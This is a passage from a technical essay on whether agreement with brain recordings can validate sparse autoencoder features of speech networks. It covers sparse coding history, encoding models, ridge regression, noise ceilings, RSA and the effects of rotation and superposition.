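odds after the test = odds before the test × P(agreement if real) / P(agreement if not real)

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that before any test a feature is as likely as not to be a unit of the network, so the odds are 1 to 1. A researcher compares it with a brain recording, in a test where real features agree with the brain 90% of the time and artefacts 80% of the time. The feature agrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, and the probability that the feature is real rises from 0.5 to

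0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Now take a test that real features pass 70% of the time and artefacts 10% of the time. The ratio is 7, and agreement raises the probability to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.88

Real features fail the harder test more often than the easier one, but passing it is much stronger evidence that a feature is real, because artefacts hardly ever pass. It would take about seventeen independent agreements on the easier test to equal one on the harder test. Results from neighbouring layers, obtained with the same sentences and patients, are not independent.

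A feature that is active whenever anyone speaks passes an easy test, because it will correlate with almost every electrode over the auditory cortex, as will many badly chosen directions. A harder test could use the features that are active on only some instances of their vowel. A researcher would predict in advance that an electrode will respond to those instances of /a/ and not to the others. Agreement would be much more surprising in this case, but the test would be as strong as the ratio of 7 only if rival dictionaries usually failed it, which researchers can check by running the same test on them.

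Results from vision suggest that the usual comparisons resemble the easy test. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) scored 47 image and video networks on how well they matched fMRI responses from ten people watching three-second clips. In most visual areas, several networks with different architectures, training data and objectives did about as well as the best one. With regression scoring, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's brain activity did. Many kinds of network can therefore be expected to score highly, including ones that work quite differently. The researchers conclude that such scores may be enough to identify a useful predictor of brain activity, but that a claim of similar computation needs stronger evidence. Kriegeskorte and Douglas had already warned that a single model's success constrains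 theory only weakly, and that researchers must compare many models.

By the same arithmetic, if a feature fails the harder test, the probability that it is real falls from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. This is evidence against the feature, but it doesn't refute it. The figure also assumes that the brain shares 70% of the network's real features. If the brain shares fewer, failing the test is weaker evidence. For example, if only 30% of real features pass and artefacts still pass 10% of the time, agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but disagreement lowers it only to 0.44.

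Speech networks probably use some features that the brain lacks. Whisper has to produce written text, so its encoder may represent pauses in whatever way best helps the decoder place commas. It also processes sound in 30-second segments, so a feature that marks where the speech in a segment ends could be useful to Whisper but not to a listener. The late layers of DeepSpeech2 could contain features whose time span stretches when speech slows down. Such a feature would probably fail a comparison with the auditory cortex, however much the network relied on it. A feature can also fail the comparison because a patient's electrode grid covers only part of the brain.

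### The oldest case

Researchers have been comparing learned dictionaries with the brain for thirty years. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain the receptive fields of simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that affects its response. For simple cells it is a small striped patch, confined to one part of the image, to one orientation and to a narrow range of stripe widths. Olshausen and Field described a piece of an image I as a weighted sum of basis functions:

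I(x, y) = a_1 φ_1(x, y) + a_2 φ_2(x, y) + …

Apart from a constant, this is the decoder of an SAE, with φ_i in place of the direction d_i and a_i in place of the activity level f_i. The training objective is also like an SAE's, with a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that favours few active coefficients. They trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Most of the functions became small striped patches. On average they covered 1.1 octaves of stripe width and were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for simple cells.

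Two further checks made the result more convincing. When Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, it recovered those components. They also applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without requiring sparsity, and got patterns spread across the whole patch, most of which resembled no known receptive field in the cortex.

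Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, reconstructed recorded speech from 30 short waveforms that could start at any moment. The waveforms began as random noise, but after training they had a sharp onset and a gradual decay, like the filters measured in nerve fibres from the ears of cats. The correlation with a recorded filter was above 0.8 for 25 of the waveforms and above 0.5 for the other five. The comparison involved some selection, because Smith and Lewicki paired each waveform with a closely matching fibre and aligned the two by hand. The waveforms themselves seem to be reproducible. According to class slides from UC San Diego (2018) on the fuller version of the study, published in 2006, repeated training from different random starts gave similar results.

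*Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (Carlson, Ming and DeWeese, 2012) compares features learned from speech with the receptive fields of neurons in the midbrain. Carlson and colleagues cut spectrograms of speech into 216-millisecond pieces, reduced each piece to 200 numbers and trained dictionaries of up to 800 entries. Some entries looked like small checkerboards, in which one frequency band excites and then suppresses the response while the neighbouring band does the reverse. Physiologists had reported such receptive fields in the inferior colliculus of gerbils and cats, and Carlson and colleagues knew of no earlier theory that predicted them. They also stress that they did not fit the model to the neurons. They varied only the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the type of spectrogram, and tried about eight combinations,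 whereas the possible shapes of a receptive field are practically unlimited.

This is the best evidence that agreement between a dictionary and the brain need not be a coincidence, but how much it supports the validation argument is a separate question.

Different algorithms can produce the same match with the brain. *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, 2011) compared five: sparse coding, an early sparse autoencoder, independent component analysis, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a network that learns the probabilities of its inputs) and K-means, which sorts inputs into groups. Each was trained on images, sounds and touch. The touch data came from 1,248 grasps of powdered objects by volunteers wearing gloves, with the powder marking the points of contact. All five algorithms reproduced many properties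 of neurons in the primary visual, auditory and touch areas, and none was decisively better than the others. None learned the blob-shaped receptive fields that some visual neurons have, and when trained on sounds, all five favoured slower changes than cat neurons do. The match is therefore about as likely under K-means as under sparse coding (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it gives little help in deciding between them.

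Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each algorithm, which would make any algorithm appear to fit better. As a check, they chose the settings using one sense and tested them on the other two. The fit was slightly worse, but the pattern of successes and failures stayed the same. They attribute the similarity among the five algorithms to their shared design, since all are designed to find a sparse representation that preserves information about the input.

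Sparsity may not be essential either. *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input* uses predicting what comes next as its objective and sparse coding as a comparison. *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields* derives receptive fields like those in the inferior colliculus from mathematical requirements on how the filters should behave, without learning a dictionary.

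The match also failed to expose a known artefact. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) points out that many of the functions Olshausen and Field obtained are copies of one another at different positions. Their method treats each patch separately, so it has to learn the same stripe again for every place it can appear. A convolutional version, which can slide one function across the whole image, produces a more varied set. Comparison with the visual cortex could hardly have revealed this artefact, because the cortex also repeats its receptive fields across the visual field, though for different reasons.

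The match with hearing also did not single out one stage of the auditory pathway. The dictionary entries that Carlson and colleagues obtained resembled receptive fields in the inferior colliculus, the thalamus and the primary auditory cortex, and a few had counterparts only in the cochlear nucleus, an earlier stage. The researchers suggest that the pathway may not be strictly hierarchical. It is awkward for the validation argument that one dictionary with no layers matched several stages at once. The match also depended on the researchers' choices. Larger dictionaries contained more varied and more complex shapes, and a spectrogram designed to imitate the ear more closely gave a worse match than an ordinary one.

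Olshausen and Field showed that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells from natural images. They did not show that the brain follows these requirements, and they expected that similar algorithms could produce the same result. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) also states that the resemblance is not strong evidence that the model matches the biological process. Still, a mismatch with neurons could count against a method. Principal components analysis failed to match them in vision, and in the glove experiment it produced patterns that ran across several fingers, unlike the receptive fields of most neurons in the touch area. The features also depended on the training data, since sparse coding learned striped patches from photographs but mostly other shapes from speech. Both the dictionaries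 and the neurons evidently reflect something about the world.

All this work aimed to explain the brain. The commentary *Neurobiology* (2006) describes Smith and Lewicki's reasoning: if the auditory code is efficient, the sparsest code for natural sounds should predict its filters. Agreement with the brain was therefore used to support a theory of hearing, not to validate the dictionary. There was also no network whose units the dictionary could misrepresent, because these researchers trained on images and sounds directly. If a dictionary of raw speech can resemble the midbrain, then an SAE feature may resemble an electrode's response because of structure in the speech that the network merely preserves.

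Later studies used a harder test than resemblance to normal neurons. They changed the input and checked whether the learned dictionary changed as the brain does. Kittens that grow up wearing goggles that blur all but one orientation develop far more neurons than normal tuned to that orientation. Rats that grow up with a pulsed tone have more neurons tuned to its frequency, and when surgeons joined two fingers of adult monkeys, many receptive fields came to span both. Saxe and colleagues altered their image, sound and glove data to match these conditions, and the learned functions shifted in the same directions as the neurons. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) tested three sparse coding models against abnormal rearing in a similar way. However, all five algorithms in the Saxe study passed, so these tests still don't favour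 one dictionary over another.

A direct comparison between dictionaries can do that. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) tested whether sparse codes with complex shapes or the standard striped filters better predicted the responses of neurons in the macaque visual cortex. The sparse codes did better. The two sets covered a similar range of spatial frequencies, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the shapes.

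## How agreement with the brain is measured

Researchers mostly use one of two kinds of score to compare how well different dictionaries match the brain. An encoding model predicts the brain's response from the network's activity, and its score is the accuracy of those predictions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether sounds that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain. Both methods work with any set of numbers that describes a sound, so researchers can apply them to whole activation vectors, dictionary features or labels that a linguist has assigned by hand.

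### Same speech, two recordings

To build an encoding model, researchers play the same speech to a network and to a listener. In *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used ECoG recordings from 1,268 usable electrodes in nine patients who had listened to half an hour of the podcast *This American Life*. They ran the same audio through HuBERT, Whisper and a similar network, WavLM.

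Shimizu and colleagues cut the audio so that self-attention could not use sound the patient had not yet heard. For each moment, they gave the network at most the 30 seconds of sound before it and kept only the last activation vector. Then they moved forward 250 milliseconds and repeated this. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes the same procedure with 16-second windows that advance by 100 milliseconds. The network computes each kept vector without any later sound, although it uses later sound for most vectors in an uncut recording. An SAE trained on uncut audio might therefore reconstruct the kept vectors less accurately, so anyone comparing its features with the brain should check this.

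The network and the recording also run at different rates. Shimizu and colleagues reduced the high-gamma signal to four values per second, or 7,200 for the whole podcast. Each value covers about the length of a syllable, during which Whisper would normally produce 12 or 13 activation vectors.

Comparisons with fMRI lose more detail. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) used fMRI recordings of people listening to 165 two-second natural sounds. They reduced each voxel's response to one number per sound, and averaged each artificial neuron's activity over the sound to match. If a dictionary feature is active only during one 80-millisecond /a/, it is active in four of the 100 vectors HuBERT produces for a two-second sound, and averaging reduces it to 4% of its level during the vowel.

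### Allowing for the brain's delay

The fMRI response is slow, so researchers usually give the regression several delayed copies of every feature, as Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) explain in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. If the scanner takes a measurement every two seconds, the model might predict the response at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each copy has its own weight, so researchers don't have to assume that blood flow follows the same time course everywhere in the brain. The copies also make the model larger. With five of them, a vector of 768 numbers needs 3,840 weights per voxel.

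For EEG and ECoG, researchers call the same device a temporal response function (TRF). If s(t) is the value of one feature at time t, such as loudness, and y(t) is the signal at one electrode, the model is:

y(t) = w_0 s(t) + w_1 s(t − 1) + w_2 s(t − 2) + … + error

The list of weights w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on is the TRF. It shows how the signal rises and falls after the feature briefly increases by one unit. With several features, each has its own list of weights, and the model adds up their contributions. Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, suggest delays of 0 to 300 milliseconds for responses from the cortex. At 128 measurements per second, that range contains 39 delays, so a spectrogram with 32 frequency bands needs 1,248 weights per electrode, and a 768-number activation vector needs 29,952.

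When the feature is loudness, a peak in the TRF at 100 milliseconds suggests that the brain takes about that long to respond. This inference is risky for features of a speech network, because their values at each moment also depend on sound from other moments. The delay in the TRF then reflects both the brain's timing and the network's.

A TRF is linear, meaning that it only multiplies features by weights and adds the results. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) replaced the TRF with a small recurrent network and an attention mechanism, and predicted ECoG responses better than linear models did from the same Whisper layers. But a more flexible mapping makes it harder to credit the result to a particular layer. Each layer of a network is a nonlinear function of the one before, so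 a sufficiently flexible mapping from the first layer could compute the tenth layer and predict brain responses just as well. For this reason, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (Ahmed, Downer and colleagues, 2025) used a linear mapping to predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys.

### Fitting the weights

The matrix X holds the features and their delayed copies, with one row per time point and one column per feature and delay. The vector y holds one electrode's responses, and b holds the weights to be found. Ordinary regression chooses b to minimize the squared error ‖y − Xb‖². This works badly for speech networks because their features are numerous and strongly correlated. If two columns are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on each fits almost as well as 1,000 on one and −998 on the other, but the second solution will fail on new data as soon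 as the columns differ slightly. If there are more columns than time points, infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

The solution has a closed form, where I is the identity matrix:

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With a single feature x, centred on zero, this reduces to b = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose λ is 100 and two features each have a true weight of 0.5. The first varies a lot, with Σx² = 900 and Σxy = 450, so ridge gives it a weight of 450/1,000 = 0.45. The second is a dictionary feature that is rarely active, with Σx² = 25 and Σxy = 12.5, so ridge gives it a weight of 12.5/125 = 0.10. The same penalty shrinks the first weight by 10% and the second by 80%. Shimizu and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance before fitting, which avoids this particular imbalance.

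Researchers choose λ by fitting the model on part of the training data with many values of λ and seeing which value gives the best predictions for the rest. They refit the model with that value, then test it on data not used in either step. Shimizu and colleagues divided the podcast into five consecutive six-minute stretches, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every stretch.

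### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is the Pearson correlation r between the predicted and the recorded response. The main alternative is R², where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average response:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Errors of scale don't affect a correlation. If the average response is zero and every prediction is exactly half the true value, the correlation r is 1 but R² is 0.75. R² is negative when the model does worse than always guessing the average. Shimizu and colleagues set negative values to zero.

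Ordinary significance tests for correlations are poorly suited to checking whether a score beats chance, because they assume independent data points and neighbouring moments in a recording are not independent. Crosse and colleagues recommend repeatedly pairing brain responses with the wrong stretches of speech and checking how often these false pairings score as well as the true one. Even a tiny correlation can pass this check if the recording is long enough, so passing gives little information about the size of the effect.

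Even a perfect model would not reach r = 1, because part of every recording is noise. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. To tell these apart, researchers play the same sound several times, since a model that receives the same sound must make the same prediction every time and can explain only the part of the response that repeats. They average the responses to half of the repetitions, do the same for the other half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is h, the noise ceiling for the average of all the repetitions is:

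r_max = √(2h / (1 + h))

With h = 0.22, the ceiling is 0.60. A model that scores r = 0.30 has reached half of the attainable correlation (0.30/0.60). Squaring correlations turns them into shares of variance, so the model has explained a quarter of the explainable variance (0.09/0.36) and 9% of the total variance. Papers differ in which of these three figures they report for the same result.

The ceiling is an estimate, and dividing by it can give absurd results when it is small and uncertain. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* reports that some corrected correlations would have exceeded 1, so the researchers set a minimum ceiling of 0.3. For example, a voxel with a correlation of 0.15 and an estimated ceiling of 0.10 would otherwise score 1.5, but with this minimum it scores 0.5. Another solution is to leave out unreliable sites.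 Ahmed and colleagues report a median corrected correlation of about 0.7 for their best network, but for speech this figure covers only the 404 of 1,718 recording channels that responded most consistently. The method also assumes that a listener responds the same way each time, which is more plausible for isolated sentences than for a story whose ending the listener now knows.

### Dividing the credit between feature sets

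Suppose a layer of HuBERT predicts an electrode well. The layer might do so only because it contains information about phonemes, which a simple list of the phonemes in the recording would also provide. To find out, researchers fit a joint model with both sets of features. A single λ is a poor fit for this purpose, since a list of 39 phonemes and a vector of 768 numbers rarely need the same penalty. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own:

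minimise ‖y − X₁b₁ − X₂b₂‖² + λ₁‖b₁‖² + λ₂‖b₂‖²

If the second set doesn't help to predict new data, the search for the best penalties makes λ₂ very large, which shrinks all the weights in b₂ towards zero. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, illustrate the benefit with an earlier experiment on people watching films. The categories of objects and actions on screen were correlated with motion, because certain objects tend to move in certain ways. A model that used only the categories predicted responses in early visual areas, which on its own would suggest that those areas represent meaning. When the researchers added a description of the motion and fitted both sets with banded ridge, the joint model gave the categories almost no weight in those areas. Banded ridge has no basis for choosing between two identical feature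 sets, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that the split between them can then depend on details such as where the search for the penalties starts. This matters for comparing dictionaries, because two SAEs trained on the same layer could have nearly identical features.

Variance partitioning turns such fits into a division of credit. It needs three scores: one for each feature set alone and one for the joint model. Take invented values of R² = 0.10 for phonetic features, 0.12 for a network layer and 0.14 for both together:

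unique to the phonetic features = 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02

unique to the layer = 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04

shared = 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.14 = 0.08

Two-thirds of what the layer explains could therefore have come from the phonetic features. This shared part doesn't establish that the electrode responds to phonemes, because the layer and the phonetic features might both predict its response through something else they have in common, such as loudness. The estimated shares can also be negative, which is impossible for an amount of variance. If the joint model fits noise in the training data and scores only 0.11 on new data, the phonetic features get a unique share of −0.01.

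Two feature sets give three parts, three give seven, and m sets give 2^m − 1, each requiring its own regression. Dupré la Tour and colleagues analyse one example with 22 feature sets, which would require about 4.2 million regressions per voxel. They instead split the joint model's prediction into one contribution per set, which needs only a single fit but doesn't separate unique from shared variance.

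### Comparing similarities instead

In RSA, the researcher measures how far apart each pair of sounds is in the network and in the brain, then compares the two lists of distances, without fitting weights. According to *Representational geometry*, the main attraction of RSA is that nobody has to work out which artificial neuron corresponds to which voxel.

Suppose a network represents each of four consonants with two numbers, the first for voicing (1 if the vocal cords vibrate) and the second for frication (1 if the sound is a fricative). Then b = (1, 0), p = (0, 0), z = (1, 1) and s = (0, 1). The squared distance between b and s is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The table lists all six pairs, with invented distances for a patch of auditory cortex.

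| Pair | Differs in | Squared distance in the network | Distance in the brain (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b–p | voicing | 1 | 0.2 |
| z–s | voicing | 1 | 0.1 |
| b–z | frication | 1 | 0.4 |
| p–s | frication | 1 | 0.4 |
| b–s | both | 2 | 0.7 |
| p–z | both | 2 | 0.6 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.85. Many researchers instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the ranks of the distances and is 0.84 here. The correlations are high because the pairs that differ in both properties are the furthest apart in both systems.

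Real studies do this on a larger scale. Tuckute and colleagues used 165 sounds, which form 13,530 pairs. For each pair, they correlated the two sounds' patterns of activity across all the voxels in the auditory cortex and took 1 minus the correlation as the distance. They did the same with the artificial neurons in each layer. They calculated the noise ceiling by comparing one participant's distances with the average of everyone else's, so it measures agreement between people rather than between repetitions.

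Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) list in their survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, is closely related to RSA but uses a table of how similar each pair of sounds is, rather than how distant. It subtracts the row and column averages from both the network's table and the brain's, then measures how closely the resulting tables match. The score is 1 if they are identical apart from overall scale.

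### What each method assumes

An encoding model fits the response at each site as a weighted sum of the network's features, whereas plain RSA uses the features without reweighting them. In the table, the invented brain distances depend more on frication than on voicing, while the network's distances depend on both equally. If differences in frication counted three times as much in the network's squared distances, the correlation would rise from 0.85 to 0.96. An encoding model can make that adjustment separately for each voxel, but plain RSA treats the unequal emphasis as a real difference between the two systems.

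The same freedom lets an encoding model ignore features unrelated to the brain's responses. Suppose the network has a third number, for loudness, and the recordings of b and s happen to be loud while those of p and z are quiet. This adds 1 to the squared distance of every pair except b–s and p–z. All six squared distances are now 2, so they cannot correlate with distances in the brain, and RSA shows no agreement. With enough sounds to fit its weights, an encoding model would set the weight for loudness to zero and predict as well as before.

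An encoding model is the more suitable test of the claim that a network contains the information the cortex responds to. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a stricter test of the claim that a whole layer is organised like the cortex, although a single prominent feature can ruin the match. Tuckute and colleagues used both methods and found that they gave mostly similar rankings of how well trained networks matched the brain. Across networks, one score accounted for 75% of the variance in the other in one group of listeners and 79% in a second group. They also caution that a high score on either method shows only that the features of the two systems are correlated across the sounds tested. Rotating the activation space changes which directions count as features, but it can leave both scores the same.

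### Choices that can change the result

Researchers have to decide which layer's score to report. Suppose all twelve layers of HuBERT predict an electrode equally well, with a true correlation of 0.20, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 0.02. The highest of the twelve scores will be about 0.23 on average, so one layer will look better than the others by chance. In practice, the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Tuckute and colleagues avoided it by choosing the best layer with one half of the sounds and scoring it on the other half. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* instead reports an average over the upper-middle layers, while *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports a score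 for every layer. An average over layers can show that one network predicts the brain better than another, but not whether successive layers match successive brain areas.

The way researchers split the recording into training and test data matters even more. If they assign individual moments at random, almost every test moment has neighbours in the training data with nearly the same sound and brain activity, so a model can score well by memorising. To avoid this, Shimizu and colleagues tested on continuous stretches of several minutes, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept whole scanner runs together. Even with a clean split, the result may not extend to other kinds of stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between predicting new responses to the same stimuli, to new stimuli of the same kind, and to stimuli of a different kind. The final six minutes of a podcast are new, but they come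 from the same programme as the rest, so success there doesn't guarantee success with other speakers or another language.

The range of penalties tested can bias a comparison between feature sets. If the best value of the penalty, λ, for one set lies outside that range, the set will score lower than it should, and the researcher may conclude that the brain doesn't represent it. Shimizu and colleagues tried 20 values of λ between 1 and 1,000, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried 30 between 10⁻⁵ and 10²⁰ for their ordinary ridge models. The two ranges are not directly comparable, since the right value depends on the scale of the data and the number of time points.

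Finally, larger feature sets tend to predict brain responses better. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves that no network has learned, predicted ECoG responses more accurately as their number grew. A dictionary of 6,144 entries could therefore outperform a smaller dictionary, or the 768-number activation vector it came from, because of its size, whether or not its features are real.

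One way to reduce this advantage is to shrink each feature set before the regression. Shimizu and colleagues did this with principal components analysis, keeping enough components to preserve 95% of the variance in each network's activation vectors. But when the features come from an SAE, each principal component mixes many dictionary features, so the regression no longer receives the separate features that the SAE was supposed to provide.

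## Why these measures cannot pick out individual features

An SAE trained on a layer of Whisper picks out 6,144 directions from the infinitely many in a 768-dimensional activation space. Calling its features the layer's units is a claim about those particular directions. A score that supports the claim should fall when other directions replace them, but the scores from RSA and ridge regression hardly change.

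### Rotating a layer

Take the four consonants coded by voicing and frication again: b = (1, 0), p = (0, 0), z = (1, 1) and s = (0, 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The first new number is (voicing + frication)/√2 and the second is (frication − voicing)/√2:

b = (0.71, −0.71), p = (0, 0), z = (1.41, 0), s = (0.71, 0.71)

Neither axis has a phonetic meaning any more. The first has the same value for b and s, which have nothing in common in this code, and the second has the same value for p and z. But the squared distance between b and s is still 0² + 1.41² = 2, and the other five distances are also unchanged. RSA uses only the distances, so its score against the invented brain data is still 0.85.

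The same is true in 768 dimensions. A rotation multiplies every activation vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I, so for any two vectors x and x′:

‖Qx − Qx′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀQᵀQ(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖²

The distance that Tuckute and colleagues used, 1 minus a correlation, is a partial exception. Correlating two activation vectors involves subtracting from each vector the average of its 768 entries. This removes one direction from the space, and a rotation changes which direction is removed. The rotation will barely change the score unless the removed direction carries an unusually large share of the activity.

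Ridge regression has the same property. Rotating every activation vector turns the data matrix X into XQ. If b was the best set of weights before the rotation, Qᵀb is the best set after it, because it gives the same predictions, XQQᵀb = Xb, and the same penalty, ‖Qᵀb‖² = ‖b‖². Suppose an electrode responds only to frication, with a weight of 0.5. The weights are (0, 0.5) on the original axes and about (0.35, 0.35) on the rotated ones. The squares of each pair sum to 0.25, and both pairs predict a response of 0.5 to s. If the regression includes delayed copies of the features, the same argument applies to each copy.

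In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) show more generally that the error of a ridge model depends on the network only through XXᵀ, the matrix of dot products between every pair of activation vectors. Rotating the activations doesn't change this matrix, since XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. They checked their theory on 516 layers from 32 image networks and found that networks with quite different internal geometry could predict the visual cortex about equally well.

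Two common steps make ridge regression depend on the axes. Rescaling every feature to the same variance does so because the variances depend on the axes, and banded ridge does so if the rotation mixes features from different bands. Rotating the features can then change the score, but the score is not guaranteed to be highest for the directions the network uses.

### Features that inherit a layer's score

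So far the regression has received whole activation vectors. Suppose a researcher gives it the dictionary features instead and finds that they predict an electrode just as well. This looks like support for the dictionary, but it follows from the way an SAE works. The SAE rebuilds each activation vector as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Any linear prediction from x̂, with weights w and a constant k, is therefore also a linear prediction from the features:

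wᵀx̂ + k = (W_decᵀw)ᵀf + (wᵀb_dec + k)

The weight on feature j is wᵀd_j, the dot product of w with that feature's direction, whether or not the feature means anything. If the reconstruction is accurate, the features can predict whatever the layer could predict. Otherwise, the features may miss wᵀ(x − x̂), the part of the prediction that depended on what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so features that predict worse than the layer could be real but incomplete.

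In the absorption example, the first dictionary contains the fricative direction p and the /s/ direction c, and the second contains p and the merged direction (p + c)/√2. Both dictionaries perfectly predict an electrode that responds at strength 1 to all fricatives. The weights are (1, 0) for the first dictionary and (1, 0.71) for the second. In the second, only the merged feature is active during an /s/, at strength 1.41, and 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The electrode's responses therefore cannot show which dictionary the network uses.

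The derivation shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a regression will find them, and dictionaries can differ in this respect. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first dictionary and 1.5 for the second, so it shrinks the second prediction more. For an electrode that responds to /f/ and "sh" but not to /s/, the first dictionary needs the weights (1, −1), with a penalty of 2, while the second needs only (1, 0), with a penalty of 1. Which prediction ridge shrinks more therefore depends on the electrode, even though the network is the same.

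Limited data has a similar effect. In the podcast recordings that Shimizu and colleagues used, four of the five stretches provide 5,760 training values per electrode. The dictionary has 6,144 features even without delayed copies, so the result depends heavily on the penalty. In the theory of Canatar and colleagues, a regression needs less data to learn the patterns in the brain's response that line up with the strongest patterns in the features. Switching from activation vectors to a dictionary changes XXᵀ, and therefore the order in which the regression learns these patterns. A dictionary may therefore predict the brain's response better than the layer it came from because it makes the response easier to learn, which is a real property of the dictionary but not the one the unit claim is about.

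The third limit applies to regressions restricted to a few features. The weights W_decᵀw can be spread over hundreds of features, so a regression restricted to ten needs a dictionary in which ten are enough.

### When shared features go undetected

The same measures can also give a low score to two systems that have exactly the same features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out how this happens. They assume that both systems encode the same list of n features, z, in fewer neurons, m, by multiplying the list by a matrix. System A produces the activity A_a z and system B the activity A_b z. For two stimuli i and j, the dot product of system A's responses is:

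(A_a z_i)ᵀ(A_a z_j) = z_iᵀG_a z_j, where G_a = A_aᵀA_a

Each entry of the Gram matrix G_a is the dot product of two features' directions, so the matrix records which features overlap and by how much. G_a could be the identity matrix without superposition, but superposition forces some features to overlap, and different features may overlap in the two systems.

Liu and colleagues compute RSA by correlating the two systems' dot products over all pairs of stimuli. They prove that with many stimuli the score approaches the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices:

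RSA ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

Here Tr(G_a G_b) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of G_a and G_b. The proof starts from the covariance of the two sets of dot products, which is the average of (z_iᵀG_a z_j)(z_jᵀG_b z_i) over pairs of stimuli. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, averaging over j turns z_j z_jᵀ into the identity matrix, and averaging over i leaves Tr(G_a G_b). Linear CKA approaches the same value.

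Three features and two neurons are enough to show the effect. In system A, the first feature raises neuron 1, the second lowers neuron 1, and the third raises neuron 2. In system B, the first feature raises neuron 1, the second raises neuron 2, and the third lowers neuron 2. As long as only one feature is active at a time, either system's neurons are enough to identify it. Both Gram matrices have 1s on the diagonal. G_a also has −1 for the overlap of the first and second features, and G_b has −1 for the overlap of the second and third. The entry-by-entry products add up to 3, and each matrix's squared entries add up to 5, so the RSA score is 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.6 out of a possible 1, even though both systems carry the same information about the same three features.

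Larger systems can do much worse. Suppose every entry of both matrices is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Then Tr(G_a G_b) averages m²nσ⁴ and Tr(G_a²) averages mn(m + n + 1)σ⁴, which makes the expected score about:

m / (m + n + 1)

With 768 neurons and 6,144 features, this is 768/6,913, or about 0.11. Regression does no better, because under the same assumptions the activity of one system would explain about m/n of the variance in the other, or 12.5%. Both figures assume perfect recordings, so correcting for a noise ceiling would not change them.

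In principle, the features can still be recovered from the neurons. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, this takes roughly k ln(n/k) neurons, where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. For 50 active features out of 6,144, that is about 240 neurons, well below the 768 available, although the theory leaves open a constant factor that could raise the number needed.

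How well the figure of 0.11 applies to Whisper and a listener depends on whether its assumptions hold for them. Speech features are correlated, since every /s/ is also a fricative. The overlaps in the two systems are probably not independent either, if both systems tend to overlap features that rarely occur together. Liu and colleagues call independent random matrices a worst case and note that some tuning in the visual system is strikingly similar across individuals and even species. The figure is best read as an indication of how low a score could fall even if the features were identical, not as a prediction for speech networks.

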